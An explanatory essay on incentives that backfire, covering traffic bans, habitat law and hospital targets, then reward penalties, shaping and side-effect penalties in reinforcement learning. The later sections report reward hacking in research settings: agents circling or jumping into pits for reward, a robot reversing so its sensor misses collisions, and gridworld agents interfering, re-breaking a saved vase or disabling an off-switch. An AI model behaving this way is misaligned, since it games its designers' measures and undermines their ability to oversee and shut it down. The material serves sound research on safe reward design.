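Many later writers concluded that households had bought a second car whose number plate ended in a different digit, and that this had made pollution worse. That would depend on how many households bought one. If an ordinary car emits 1 unit of pollution a day and an old second car emits 3, a household that uses the old car only on the banned day raises its weekday total from 5 to 7. A household that doesn't drive that day cuts its total from 5 to 4. Pollution therefore rises only if more than a third of these households buy a second car. If someone drives the old car on all four weekdays it is allowed out, the household's total rises to 16, and pollution rises if more than one household in 12 buys a second car.

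Few households seem to have bought a second car to get around the driving ban. In later data, only about 1.2% of Mexico City households owned two cars that were both likely to be subject to the ban. The share among car owners must be higher, but it would have to be about seven times as high to reach one in 12. *Who Drives, Where, and When?*, a transport research report, covers 235 papers that mention such bans. Only nine test the second-car explanation directly, and none of the nine gives strong evidence that second cars do much to undo the bans' effects.

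In one of the tests, households with a restricted car were no more likely to own a second car than similar households with an exempt car of about the same age. That comparison was only possible after 1996, when the city began to exempt cleaner cars, so it doesn't rule out a burst of buying in 1990. However, vehicle registrations also grew no faster in the Mexico City area than in the rest of the country after the ban began.

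Drivers had easier ways to avoid the ban. They could move trips to another day, keep to roads with few police, or later buy a newer, exempt car. By 2017 most cars in the metropolitan area were exempt. These responses would explain why pollution failed to fall, but they don't imply that it rose.

Even the finding that the air did not improve is open to dispute. Salas re-examined Davis's study in *Evaluating Public Policies with High Frequency Data* and found that reasonable changes in method could dramatically alter its conclusions. Davis later studied the city's 2008 extension of the ban to Saturdays. Fleet Management Weekly reports that he compared eight major pollutants before and after the change and again found no improvement.

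Other cities have had more success. Research Outreach's *License-plate-based driving restrictions* (2022) describes the first systematic review of the subject, by Erick Guerra and colleagues. Of 40 papers that estimate effects on pollution or congestion, 20 report a reduction, nine report no effect or an increase, and 11 are mixed. Studies of Beijing generally find a reduction. People there have to win a lottery with long odds before they can buy a car, which makes it hard to get round the ban by buying a second one, though the two cities differ in many other ways.

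### Cutting the pines before the woodpeckers come

The red-cockaded woodpecker nests in old living pines in the south-eastern United States. The Endangered Species Act forbids landowners from killing the bird or damaging its habitat, so a colony can prevent an owner from harvesting the timber around it. The restriction depends on the birds' presence, so an owner can avoid it by cutting the pines before they are old enough to attract the birds.

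If a stand of timber would fetch $100,000 today, and letting it mature is worth $110,000 in today's money, the owner would normally wait. But if the arrival of woodpeckers would bring logging restrictions that make the timber worthless, cutting now is the better choice when the chance of their arrival exceeds one in 11. A harsher restriction makes early cutting more attractive, as long as it applies only where there are birds.

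Lueck and Michael (2003), in *Preemptive Habitat Destruction under the Endangered Species Act*, tested this using 1984–1990 data from more than 1,000 forest plots in North Carolina. Owners were more likely to harvest plots closer to woodpecker colonies, and they harvested the trees there at a younger age. Because the data describe the trees themselves, they are evidence of a real loss of future habitat.

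The law seems to have backfired on plots like these. Land near colonies may differ from other land in ways that also encourage early cutting, but the result is what we would expect if owners were protecting their timber. We can't tell from this result whether the law left the species worse off, because the same rules protected the old trees where woodpeckers already lived.

### Penalties for hospital readmissions

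Since October 2012 Medicare, the American public insurance programme for older people, has paid less to hospitals whose patients return within 30 days more often than expected. The penalty first covered heart attacks, heart failure and pneumonia. It counts only formal admissions, so a hospital can instead keep a returning patient "under observation", which may mean the same kind of bed and treatment but counts as outpatient care.

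Zuckerman, Sheingold and colleagues (2016), in *Readmissions, Observation, and the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program*, found that readmissions for the three conditions covered by the penalty fell from 21.5% to 17.8% between 2007 and 2015, while observation stays after discharge rose from 2.6% to 4.7%. Relabelling readmissions as observation stays could therefore explain at most 2.1 of the 3.7 percentage points. It probably explains much less, because observation stays rose almost as much for conditions that the penalty did not cover, and hospitals that reduced readmissions more did not tend to increase observation stays more.

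A change in Medicare's paperwork may have mattered more. Medicare compares each hospital's readmissions with the number expected given how ill its patients are. Around the time the penalty was being introduced, Medicare began accepting more diagnoses on each claim. Patients then looked sicker on paper, which improved hospitals' adjusted figures even if hospitals had neither changed their care nor gamed the measure. Ody, Msall and colleagues calculate that this change accounts for about half of the apparent improvement (*Decreases in Readmissions Credited to Medicare's Program to Reduce Hospital Readmissions Have Been Overstated*, 2019).

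The more serious worry is that hospitals turned away people who needed a bed. Wadhera, Joynt Maddox and colleagues (2018) examined about eight million Medicare hospital stays. After the penalty, deaths within 30 days of discharge rose relative to earlier trends among patients with heart failure and pneumonia, but not heart attacks. Most of the increase was among patients who had not returned to hospital, as we would expect if hospitals were turning sick people away. But deaths within 45 days of the original admission showed no significant increase.

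Khera, Dharmarajan and colleagues (2018) used similar Medicare data and found that deaths after heart failure were already rising before the penalty, and that the trend did not change when the penalty was announced or took effect. The two teams disagree mainly about what would have happened without the penalty, which is hard to settle with more years of the same records. Recorded readmissions fell, and some of that fall was probably real. The evidence that the penalty increased deaths depends too much on the method used to be reliable.

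### Did English patients gain from the targets?

The case for England's health service targets rests on a comparison with Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, which did not publish star ratings or tie them to sanctions. Few other schemes allow such a comparison. *Using targets and incentives to improve the quality of public services*, a case study for the REF (the British government's assessment of university research), describes the four health services as very similar apart from how their governments ran them.

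According to official figures, almost nobody waiting for a planned hospital admission in England at the end of March 2003 had been waiting more than 12 months, compared with 10% in Scotland, 16% in Wales and 22% in Northern Ireland. Reported waits had fallen dramatically in England since 2000 but had not generally improved in the other three countries, so a UK-wide trend can't explain the difference. A publication from the LSE, where Bevan works, quotes the health-policy writer Nicholas Timmins as saying that English waits fell "sharply and steadily" and that the regime undoubtedly worked.

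But hospitals supplied these figures themselves, and those in England had the strongest reason to falsify them. The National Audit Office reported in 2001 that nine English hospital organisations had inappropriately adjusted their waiting lists, affecting nearly 6,000 patient records. Some of this was deliberate, and some came from junior staff following incorrect procedures. In 2002 another auditor made spot checks at 41 organisations and found deliberate misreporting at three and errors at 19, though most of the errors may have been honest.

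The surveys of emergency patients are more useful here. Between 2002–03 and 2004–05, the official share of patients seen within four hours rose from 90% to 96%, while the share in the surveys rose from 69% to 77%. The official figures still made the hospitals look better than the surveys did, but the improvement was slightly larger in the surveys, at 8 percentage points compared with 6.

The National Audit Office also found that shorter stays in emergency departments had made patients more satisfied, even though more people were using the departments. Together, these findings are good evidence that emergency waits really fell. They cannot separate the effect of the targets from the effects of the publicity and the fear of dismissal, because all three began at the same time.

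A shorter wait does not mean better treatment. One study that Bevan and Hood cite found no relation between a hospital's star rating and the quality of its adult intensive care. They do not estimate the regime's net effect, because nobody had measured how much performance had deteriorated in areas without targets. But they do not recommend that the government abandon targets, because the alternatives, such as direct orders from central government or grants for particular activities, have well-known problems too.

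## How does a penalty term change what a learned system does?

Unlike parents and hospital managers, a system trained by reinforcement learning has no fears, habits or loyalties that affect how it responds to a penalty, because training adjusts it only according to the number that the designer's code computes. In the terms used for the day-care fine, e and m are zero and only the fine f remains, so a penalty term can't backfire by displacing goodwill. It only subtracts from the reward, and the best policy still engages in the penalised behaviour wherever doing so adds more than λ per unit to the rest of the reward.

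Suppose the warehouse robot has four shortcuts. Each causes one collision, and they bring in 5, 3.5, 2 and 0.5 units of extra reward. A λ of 1 eliminates only the last, a λ of 3 leaves the first two, and a λ of 6 leaves none. If a collision does 3 units' worth of damage, a λ of 3 is right, because the two remaining shortcuts bring in more than the damage they do. If the designer wants no collisions at all, λ has to exceed the value of the best shortcut, which the designer may not know and which can change. If the firm doubles the reward for deliveries, the shortcuts bring in 10, 7, 4 and 1, and a λ of 6 no longer eliminates the first two.

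### A penalty that makes failure attractive

A penalty can also change behaviour that the designer wasn't thinking about. Suppose a robot earns 10 for reaching a goal 30 steps away and loses 10 for falling into a pit 2 steps away. Either event ends the episode, which is the usual name for one attempt at a task. To make the robot hurry, the designer charges c for every step. Going to the goal then earns 10 − 30c, and going to the pit earns −10 − 2c:

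| Cost per step | Goal | Pit | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 7 | −10.2 | goal |
| 0.5 | −5 | −11 | goal |
| 1 | −20 | −12 | pit |

The two policies score equally when 28c = 20, or at a penalty of about 0.71 per step. Above that, the best policy is to jump into the pit. This shortens episodes from 30 steps to 2, so the penalty has worked by the designer's own measure.

Training can go wrong at a step penalty much lower than 0.71. The table compares the goal with the pit, but a robot that has just started training has probably never reached the goal, only wandered about and fallen into the pit. If the episode stops after 200 steps, a step penalty of 0.1 gives wandering a score of −20 and the pit a score of −10.2. The robot may learn to jump in, stop exploring, and never find out that reaching the goal would score 7. Wandering scores better than the pit only if the step penalty is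 below about 0.05.

The designer could raise the loss for the pit to 40, which moves the switching point from 0.71 to about 1.79, but would also have to raise the loss for every other way of ending the episode early. A discount avoids this problem. Designers usually multiply a reward that arrives t steps later by γ^t, where γ (gamma) is slightly below 1. With γ = 0.99 and no step cost, the goal is worth about 7.4 and the pit about −9.8. The robot still gains by hurrying to the goal but never by jumping into the pit.

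Rewarding each step has the opposite effect. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) warns that repeated per-step bonuses can favour longer episodes or delay the end of the task. The Go program that learned to pass forever also stalled, though in that case the rules of the game made stalling possible.

### Rewards for progress

The best-known early failure came from a reward with no matching penalty. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained a program to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. Riding at random would rarely reach the goal, so they added rewards along the way, a technique called shaping. According to their account, quoted in Klassen's (2016) lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, they first rewarded the program for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding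 away. The program rode in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around the starting point, collecting reward on the half of each lap that headed towards the goal and losing nothing on the other half.

Klassen reduces the problem to a line of four positions with a goal at the right-hand end. Each move has a reward of -1, except the move into the goal, which has a reward of 100. With a bonus of 3 for each step to the right before the goal, a step to the right gains 2 and a step back loses 1, so going back and forth gains 1 each time. A bicycle that rides straight to the goal from the left-hand end collects 106, but it would collect 107 if it doubled back once and 206 if it doubled back a hundred times. Without a discount, it can always collect more by doubling back again before it finishes.

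The remedy comes from the paper that the slides explain. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced several known shaping bugs to bonuses of this kind. They proposed giving every situation s a number Φ(s), its potential, which might be an estimate of how close it is to the goal. The added reward for moving from s to s′ is then

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

In Klassen's example, the four positions have potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9. A step to the right still earns the bonus of 3, but a step back now loses 3 as well as the usual 1. Going back and forth loses 2 in total, the same as before anyone added a bonus.

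This works for every route, because each step subtracts the potential that the previous step added. When we discount the added rewards and sum them over T steps, everything in between cancels and leaves

γ^T Φ(end) − Φ(start)

Without a discount, a lap that returns to its starting point earns no shaping reward. With a discount, a lap can earn a small amount if the potential is negative, but even endless circling earns at most −Φ(start) in total, which a rider who goes straight to the goal also earns. Shaping therefore adds the same amount to every policy's total, so the best policy does not change. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* also proves that any other kind of added reward may change the best policy, unless the designer knows more about the task.

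According to *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026), the guarantee holds even if the potential is badly wrong, as long as every situation that ends the episode has a potential of zero. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that the system keeps any potential it receives on the last step, because no later step subtracts it. Suppose the designer of the pit example, with a penalty of 0.1 per step, mistakenly gives the pit a potential of 20 and the start and the goal a potential of 0. Ending in the pit then earns the system 9.8, which is more than it earns by reaching the goal. Setting the pit's potential to zero makes the goal the best outcome again.

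A bad potential can still slow learning. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* proves that for several learning methods, shaping with a potential has the same effect as starting the system with particular estimates of how much each action is worth. Good starting estimates save work, but the system has to unlearn bad ones.

Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, trained an agent to cross a nine-by-nine grid while seeing only a few squares around itself. In one task, a strip of lava with a single gap lay across the way, and stepping into the lava ended the episode with no reward. When the agent received a bonus for getting closer to the goal and no penalty for moving away, none of 20 runs learned the task. The agent could collect a reward of 0.118 by stepping back and forth between two neighbouring squares,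 which took six actions including turns. Repeated forever, this gives a discounted return of about 2, comparable with the return for reaching the goal.

They also tested two potentials in the lava task. One based on the shortest walkable route made the agent learn faster than it did with no shaping. One based on straight-line distance gave no clear benefit and more than doubled lava deaths early in training. Khabibullaev and Dandekar had predicted more deaths. Their potentials run from −1 at the start to 0 at the goal, and the lava must also have a potential of 0 because it ends the episode. An agent halfway across gets an immediate 0.5 for stepping into the lava, but only about 0.12 for the best step towards the goal. Over a whole episode the two routes collect the same added reward, so dying is never the best policy. But an agent that is still learning responds to the rewards of single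 steps, and the step into the lava has the larger reward. The shortest-route potential also failed in some runs on a task with walls instead of lava and a narrower field of view, where the agent got stuck in loops and never learned.

Adding a potential cannot fix a bad penalty, because it preserves the best policy under the existing reward, including that policy's mistakes. If each step carries a penalty of 1, ending in the pit scores 8 more than reaching the goal, and a potential that is zero at both raises the two totals equally. A designer who penalises collisions wants to change the best policy, which a potential by definition cannot do. According to *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, most successful uses of reinforcement learning in robotics have relied on simpler bonuses and penalties, which do not guarantee that the best policy stays the same.

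### When no weight gives the wanted result

Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, show that there may be no λ that gives a designer the desired amount of the unwanted behaviour. In their example, a system chooses an angle x between 0 and 90 degrees. Its loss on the task, which it should minimise, is cos x. The unwanted quantity is sin x, which must not exceed a limit ε (epsilon). As x increases, the loss falls and the unwanted quantity rises, so the best permitted choice is the x at which sin x equals ε. If ε is 0.5, x is 30 degrees and the loss is about 0.87.

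Now replace the limit with a penalty, so that the system minimises cos x + λ sin x:

| λ | Total at 0° | Total at 30° | Total at 90° | System chooses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.12 | 0.5 | 90° |
| 1 | 1 | 1.37 | 1 | 0° or 90° |
| 2 | 1 | 1.87 | 2 | 0° |

The total forms an arch for every λ, so its lowest point is always at one end. When λ is below 1, the limit has no effect, and the unwanted quantity reaches 1, twice what it should be. When λ is above 1, the system over-complies, cutting the unwanted quantity to zero and increasing the loss on the task. The wanted answer never gives the lowest total, and at a λ of about 0.58 it gives the highest.

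The warehouse robot can behave in the same way. Suppose one set of routes earns 10 units with 4 collisions a shift, another earns 4 units with none, and the designer will accept an average of 2 collisions a shift. Using each set on half the shifts would earn an average of 7 units and meet the limit. But the robot chooses the first set whenever λ, the penalty per collision, is below 1.5 and the second whenever it is above. At exactly 1.5, both sets and every mixture of them are worth the same, so the reward does not favour the mixture the designer wants.

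In other problems a suitable λ does exist. If the loss and the unwanted quantity both curve upwards like a bowl, some λ makes the system stop at the limit, but the designer still has to find it. Ramirez and colleagues trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits while using at most half of its connections. A λ of 0.001 left 84.5% of the connections in use, and a λ of 1 left 25.3%. They needed five more complete training runs to get within one percentage point of 50%.

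A second test used 400 data points in two classes and required the average predicted probability of one class to be at least 70%. Twenty values of λ were tried, most of them spread over six orders of magnitude, and none gave 70%. A λ of 1 gave 54%, and the next value, 2.15, gave 75% but cut accuracy to 74%. Ramirez and colleagues concede that a finer search between the two might well succeed. The test shows that a suitable λ can be hard to find, which is a weaker result than the cosine example's proof that one may not exist.

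### Limits with a moving weight

The alternative is to state the limit and let λ adjust. In the Lagrangian method, named after the mathematician Joseph-Louis Lagrange, training alternates between improving the system at the current λ and updating λ by the rule

new λ = old λ + η × (recorded amount − limit)

where η (eta) sets the size of the adjustment and λ never falls below zero. Suppose the robot's limit is 2 collisions a shift and η is 0.1. Training starts with λ at zero and the robot records 12 collisions, so λ rises to 1. If the robot then records 7, λ rises to 1.5. It keeps rising until the robot records 2, and falls if the robot records fewer. A λ that never stops rising often means that the system cannot meet the limit at all.

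With this method, Ramirez and colleagues hit the 70% target for 15 of 20 values of η, with an accuracy of 84%. The five smallest values failed because λ rose too slowly to reach the target in the time allowed. The method added about 5% to the training time in this test and less than 2% in the digit test. Ramirez and colleagues also argue that a stated limit makes designers more accountable. Anyone can check whether a robot has had more than 2 collisions, and raising the limit to 4 is a visible decision, while lowering λ looks like routine tuning.

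The simple version of the method fails on Ramirez and colleagues' cosine example. At any fixed λ, the system's best response is at one end of the range, either 0 or 90 degrees. The system can therefore jump to 90 degrees, stay there while λ climbs, jump to 0 when λ is high enough, and jump back once λ has fallen. For some limits it stops at one end instead. Ramirez and colleagues had to add damping, which makes λ respond to the size of the current violation as well as to the accumulated past ones. λ then rises as soon as the system drifts above the limit and falls as soon as the system drifts below, which holds the system in place. With enough damping, the method found the right answer for every limit they tested, from 0.1 to 0.8.

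Ramirez and colleagues discuss several objections to using limits instead of penalties. Many unwanted quantities have no natural threshold, and a penalty suits those better, since a limit can make one result acceptable and a nearly identical one unacceptable. Penalties are also simpler and often good enough after a little tuning. Limits can be hard to enforce when each update relies on a noisy estimate from a small batch of data, and damping adds more settings to tune. They accept all this but reply that a designer with a non-negotiable requirement should still solve the problem with that requirement as a limit. I think that is right in principle, although their experiments are small and none uses reinforcement learning.

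A system that meets a limit on its training data may break it on new data. Ramirez and colleagues answer that penalties generalise no better. This is a fair defence of limits, but with either method, a designer who needs a guarantee has to test the system in the conditions where people will use it.

A system can still game a limit on a bad measure. The robot that reverses into the shelves, causing collisions that its bumper sensor misses, meets any limit on recorded collisions. The moving weight may make this more likely, because while the robot exceeds its limit, λ keeps rising and reversing becomes more attractive. Once the robot has learned to reverse, the recorded count drops, λ stops rising, and the system appears to comply. A limit also gives the system no reason to do better than the limit, much as a uniform target lets good managers relax, so a robot allowed 2 collisions a shift will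 have 2 if collisions save time.

### Why more training can make the result worse

Even without an added penalty, training long enough on a slightly wrong reward can do harm. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) explain why results can improve at first and then get worse. They compare the reward used in training, which they call the proxy, with a true reward that represents what the designer wants.

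A policy can be described by how often it takes each action in each situation, with later steps given less weight. These frequencies can't be negative, and a system that does more of one thing has to do less of another, so the possible policies form a solid shape with flat sides. Each reward function corresponds to a direction in this shape, and a policy earns more the further it lies in that direction.

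Training usually starts somewhere in the middle of the shape and moves roughly in the direction that raises the proxy reward fastest. If the proxy and the true reward point less than 90 degrees apart, the true reward rises too. Eventually the policy reaches a side of the shape and has to move along it. This new direction still raises the proxy reward but may lower the true reward.

A cleaning robot with nine hours a day gives a small example. The proxy pays 2 for each hour of sweeping and 1 for each hour of scrubbing, but the true reward is 1 for sweeping and 2 for scrubbing. At first the robot acts at random and divides its time equally:

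| Stage of training | Idle | Sweeping | Scrubbing | Proxy | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 | 9 |
| No idle time left | 0 | 6 | 3 | 15 | 12 |
| End | 0 | 9 | 0 | 18 | 9 |

The robot can raise the proxy fastest by turning idle hours into sweeping, which gains 2 per hour and also helps the designer. Once the idle time runs out, it can earn more only by replacing scrubbing with sweeping. The proxy keeps rising, but the true reward falls back to where it started. A designer who checked the robot halfway through would have thought the reward was fine, because the first three hours of added sweeping replaced only idle time.

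After the policy reaches a side, the true reward can fall only if the angle between the two rewards is larger than the angle between the proxy and a line pointing straight out of that side. In the example, these angles are 60 and 30 degrees. Even then, the true reward may not fall, because it may also increase in the direction the policy slides. As training continues, the policy reaches sides that are more nearly perpendicular to the proxy's direction, so the second angle shrinks and a fall becomes more likely. If the angle between the two rewards is small, the true reward may never fall.

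El-Mhamdi and Hoang's heavy-tailed errors also make a measure fail under optimization pressure, but for a different reason. The cleaning example has no errors. The reward for an hour of sweeping is too high by the same amount throughout training, and the harm arises because time is limited, as it is for Holmstrom and Milgrom's teacher.

To see how common the pattern is, Karwowski and colleagues generated small artificial tasks, such as grids, cliffs and branching trees, and gave each a true reward and ten proxies at various distances from it. They solved every task repeatedly, each time putting more weight on the proxy and less on random behaviour. The true reward fell from an earlier peak in 19.3% of the experiments. That figure depends on how they chose the tasks and proxies, and we can't infer from it how often a large neural network trained for a practical job would show the same decline.

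Karwowski and colleagues also derive a rule for when to stop training. The designer must first set an upper bound, θ, on the angle between the proxy and the true reward. Training should stop when the gain in the proxy per unit of change in behaviour falls below sin θ times what it would be if no side were in the way. For the cleaning robot, θ is 60 degrees and sin θ is about 0.87. Turning idle time into sweeping raises the proxy at the full rate, but turning scrubbing into sweeping raises it at only half that rate. Since half is less than 0.87, the rule stops training at the second row of the table.

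The rule prevented the decline in every experiment, but it can lose reward by stopping too early. It stops as soon as any possible true reward within the angle θ might start to fall, even if that isn't the reward the designer wants. If the proxy had been correct all along, stopping the cleaning robot at 15 would have lost 3 of a possible 18. On average, the rule lost between 10% and 44% of the true reward, depending on the type of task. Karwowski and colleagues recommend it mainly where avoiding a decline is essential.

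It also offers no protection if the designer underestimates θ. A designer who believed the cleaning robot's two rewards were at most 20 degrees apart would stop only when the rate fell below 34%, and the robot would no longer scrub at all. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating the angle with a more expensive way of judging the true reward, such as expert opinion.

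## Can a penalty on side effects cause side effects?

A designer has to anticipate collisions to penalise them. A robot carrying a box across a room might break a vase, scratch the floor or block a doorway, and nobody can list everything it should leave alone. Researchers have therefore looked for a general penalty on side effects, meaning changes to the world that the task doesn't require. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2019), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, found that such penalties can lead a simulated robot to do damage it would rarely do without them.

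A ban on irreversible changes would be simpler, but it would stop a kitchen robot from making an omelette, because nobody can unbreak an egg. With a penalty, the reward for the omelette can outweigh the cost of the eggs, while the second or two saved by walking through a vase doesn't outweigh the cost of the vase. At each step the system receives

r − λ·d(s, s′)

where r is the reward for the task, s is the state of the world, and s′ is the baseline, the state that the designer compares it with. The deviation measure d turns the difference between the two into a number, and λ is again the price of one unit. Carbon-credit schemes need a baseline too, to estimate what a plant would have emitted without the credits.

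### Taking away the sushi

If a side-effect penalty uses the obvious baseline, the state of the world when the system starts work, it applies to every later change, whoever causes it. Krakovna and colleagues tested this in a gridworld, a simulated room made of squares, where a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry customer. The robot earns a reward of 50 for reaching a goal square, and it can get there just as quickly whether or not it knocks the dish off the belt. Once the customer eats the sushi, the starting state cannot be restored, which adds to the robot's penalty. The robot learned to avoid that part of the penalty by knocking the dish off the belt before the customer could eat the sushi, a behavior the researchers call interference.

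The scale runs from 0, the harmful behaviour, to 1, the best. A robot with no penalty scored 0.8, since it had no reason to touch the sushi and usually left it alone. With the starting state as the baseline, penalties based on relative reachability and attainable utility (two deviation measures explained below) lowered the score to 0. A cruder measure did no harm here, but only because it was at its maximum whatever the robot did.

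The problem disappears if the baseline is inaction, meaning the state the world would now be in if the robot had done nothing since the start. The customer eats the sushi in that case too, so there is no difference to penalise.

### Saving a vase and then breaking it

The inaction baseline causes a different problem when the robot's task is to prevent something. In another gridworld, the belt carries a vase that will break when it reaches the end, and the robot earns 50 for taking it off. If the robot had done nothing, the vase would have broken, so an unbroken vase counts as a deviation for the rest of the 20-step episode. The robot collects its reward and then puts the vase back on the belt, where it goes on to break. Krakovna and colleagues call this offsetting.

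For a simple version, suppose that an untouched vase breaks at step 4. The deviation is 1 at any step where the vase is off the belt but would have been on it, or whole but would have been broken. The robot takes the vase off at step 1 and either leaves it there or puts it back at step 3, in which case it breaks at step 5:

| Step | Vase in the baseline | Penalty if the robot leaves it off | Penalty if the robot puts it back |
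|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | on the belt | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | on the belt | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | on the belt | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | broken | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | broken | 1 | 0 |
| 6–20 | broken | 15 | 0 |
| Total | | 20 | 3 |

With a penalty weight λ of 1, the robot scores 30 if it saves the vase and 47 if it saves the vase and then breaks it. Changing λ doesn't help, because at any value above zero, breaking the saved vase incurs a smaller penalty than leaving it intact. If λ exceeds about 17, the robot scores highest by leaving the vase on the belt.

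In the test, a robot with no penalty scored 0.98. With the inaction baseline, five of the eight versions of the penalty led the robot to put the vase back, and another did so some of the time. The other two avoided this because they counted only irreversible losses. The robot can always return the vase to the belt, so these versions did not penalize taking it off, and the robot had no penalty to offset by putting it back.

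Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, introduced a repair called the stepwise inaction baseline. It compares each action with doing nothing at that one step, after everything the robot has already done:

s′ at step t = the state that follows from s at step t − 1 if the robot does nothing

In the example, the robot gets a penalty of 1 for taking the vase off the belt at step 1. From step 2 on, the penalty is zero as long as the robot leaves the vase alone, because the vase would be off the belt even if the robot did nothing. Putting it back at step 3 brings another penalty of 1. With a λ of 1, saving the vase now scores 49, and saving it and then breaking it scores 48. In Krakovna and colleagues' test, every version of the penalty passed with this baseline.

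Comparing only the next state would miss delayed harm. If a robot puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still whole a moment later, and by the time it breaks, the baseline already includes the breakage. Both teams therefore run two simulations in which the robot does nothing further, one starting from the state after its action and the other from the state after inaction, and penalise the difference between the two futures.

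### When a hundred broken vases cost as much as one

A penalty can also fail because of its deviation measure. The simplest measure in these tests is unreachability:

d = 1 − R(s, s′)

R(x, y) measures how easily the system can get from state x to state y. It is 1 if the system is already in state y, decreases as the number of steps needed grows, and is 0 if the system can't reach y. Once a robot has broken one vase, it can never return to a baseline in which the vase is whole, so R is 0 and the deviation is at its maximum of 1. Breaking 99 more vases can't raise it. Krakovna and colleagues call this magnitude insensitivity.

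In their test, a box blocks the way to the goal. The robot can push it into a corner, where it will stay for good, or take a slightly longer route and push it to one side. Either way, the robot ends up on the far side of the box and can't restore the exact starting position. Both routes therefore receive the same penalty, and the robot takes the shorter one. The unreachability penalty scored 0 with all three baselines, as did a robot with no penalty. The penalty didn't help in this test, whereas it made the behaviour worse in the sushi and vase tests.

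Their remedy, relative reachability, takes every possible state x and averages how much harder it has become to reach:

d = (1/n) Σ max(R(s′, x) − R(s, x), 0)

where n is the number of states. Suppose that there are 100 states and that the robot could reach all of them from the baseline, ignoring how long it takes. After pushing the box aside it can still reach 90, and after pushing it into the corner only 40. The deviations are 0.1 and 0.6. If the corner route saves two steps worth 1 each, the robot chooses the safer route whenever λ is above 4. In the box test, relative reachability did almost as well as possible with every baseline.

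### Keeping other goals within reach

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli measure deviation by goals instead of states. The designer supplies some auxiliary reward functions, which can be random, and the system learns how much reward it could collect under each of them. If Qᵢ(s, a) is what it could collect for auxiliary goal i after taking action a, the penalty is

λ × Σ|Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, nothing)| / Σ Qᵢ(s, nothing)

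Attainable utility preservation penalizes an action for changing how well the system could achieve a set of auxiliary goals, compared with doing nothing. Suppose three auxiliary goals are worth 10, 8 and 2 if the system does nothing, and 10, 5 and 3 if it takes some action. The changes add up to 4 out of a total of 20, so the deviation is 0.2. Breaking a machine makes many goals harder to achieve, probably including the one the designer should have specified, so the penalty may protect that goal even though the system was never given it. In one test, five random auxiliary goals were enough.

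The penalty covers gains as well as losses to deter a system from disabling its off-switch. A system can't pursue any goal after someone switches it off, so disabling the switch increases nearly every Q, and a penalty on losses alone would not deter that. However, Krakovna and colleagues point out that penalising gains can also discourage useful changes.

Turner and colleagues ran five gridworld tests. The table shows whether each method avoided the side effect:

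| Method | Wedging a crate in a corner | Bumping into a person | Disabling the off-switch | Putting the vase back | Blocking someone's delivery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attainable utility, stepwise baseline | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Same, without planning ahead | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Same, starting-state baseline | yes | yes | no | yes | no |
| Same, inaction baseline | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
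| Same, penalising losses only | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Relative reachability, inaction baseline | yes | yes | no | no | yes |
| No penalty | no | no | no | yes | yes |

The version that doesn't plan ahead fails the off-switch test because it looks only one step ahead. The system has two steps in which to disable the switch, so if it does nothing at the first, it can still act at the second. For an auxiliary goal that gives a reward of 1 for every step the system stays on, acting immediately gains only 1 more than waiting, so the penalty before scaling is 1. The penalty would be about 250 if the action were compared with being shut down.

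Turner and colleagues expect that relative reachability would pass all five tests if it used the stepwise baseline and counted gains. The table is therefore stronger evidence about those two choices than about which measure is better.

These are small worlds, and the researchers built each one to expose a known fault, so a penalty that passes these tests could still have others. Krakovna and colleagues also gave their penalties a considerable advantage by trying eight values of λ in each test and keeping the one with the best true performance, which the robot could not observe. A designer who could measure true performance that well would have less need for a general penalty.

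### From dozens of states to billions

Relative reachability in its exact form compares every state with every other, so the computation grows with the square of the number of states. A gridworld may have a few dozen states, but a robot in an ordinary room could face billions. Wainwright and Eckersley, who built a harder set of tests, wrote in *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) that both relative reachability and attainable utility needed further research before anyone could apply them to large, changing environments.

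*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) proposes a way to avoid some of these problems. The system is rewarded for remaining able to do other tasks later, but only those that would have been possible by default. The exact version of this method avoided both side effects and interference in four gridworlds, but ran out of memory on a fifth, which had three boxes and three coins. A version that approximated the calculation with a neural network could run on the fifth, where it caused about one side effect per episode, compared with three without the reward.

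The largest test of attainable utility used SafeLife, which is based on Conway's Game of Life, a grid whose cells live or die depending on their neighbours. The system earns reward for building or removing certain patterns, and the side-effect score measures how much it disturbs green patterns that the reward ignores. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, used a single auxiliary goal, which a small network derived from what the system saw while moving at random. They compared the results with those of the same learning method without a penalty:

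| Task | Reward | Side effects |
|---|---|---|
| Building patterns, easier levels | higher | 28% as many |
| Removing patterns | about the same | about 75% as many |
| Building among more green patterns | lower | 63% as many |
| Building while new cells appear at random | 111% as much | 39% as many |

Training took 8 hours on a graphics processor instead of 6. Turner and colleagues suspect that reward sometimes rose because the penalty happened to guide learning, as reward shaping does. They also tested a penalty on every difference from the starting state. This reduced side effects more than the first penalty did in two of the three tasks where nothing changed by itself, but it lowered reward. When new cells appeared at random, the system wandered and usually got no reward.

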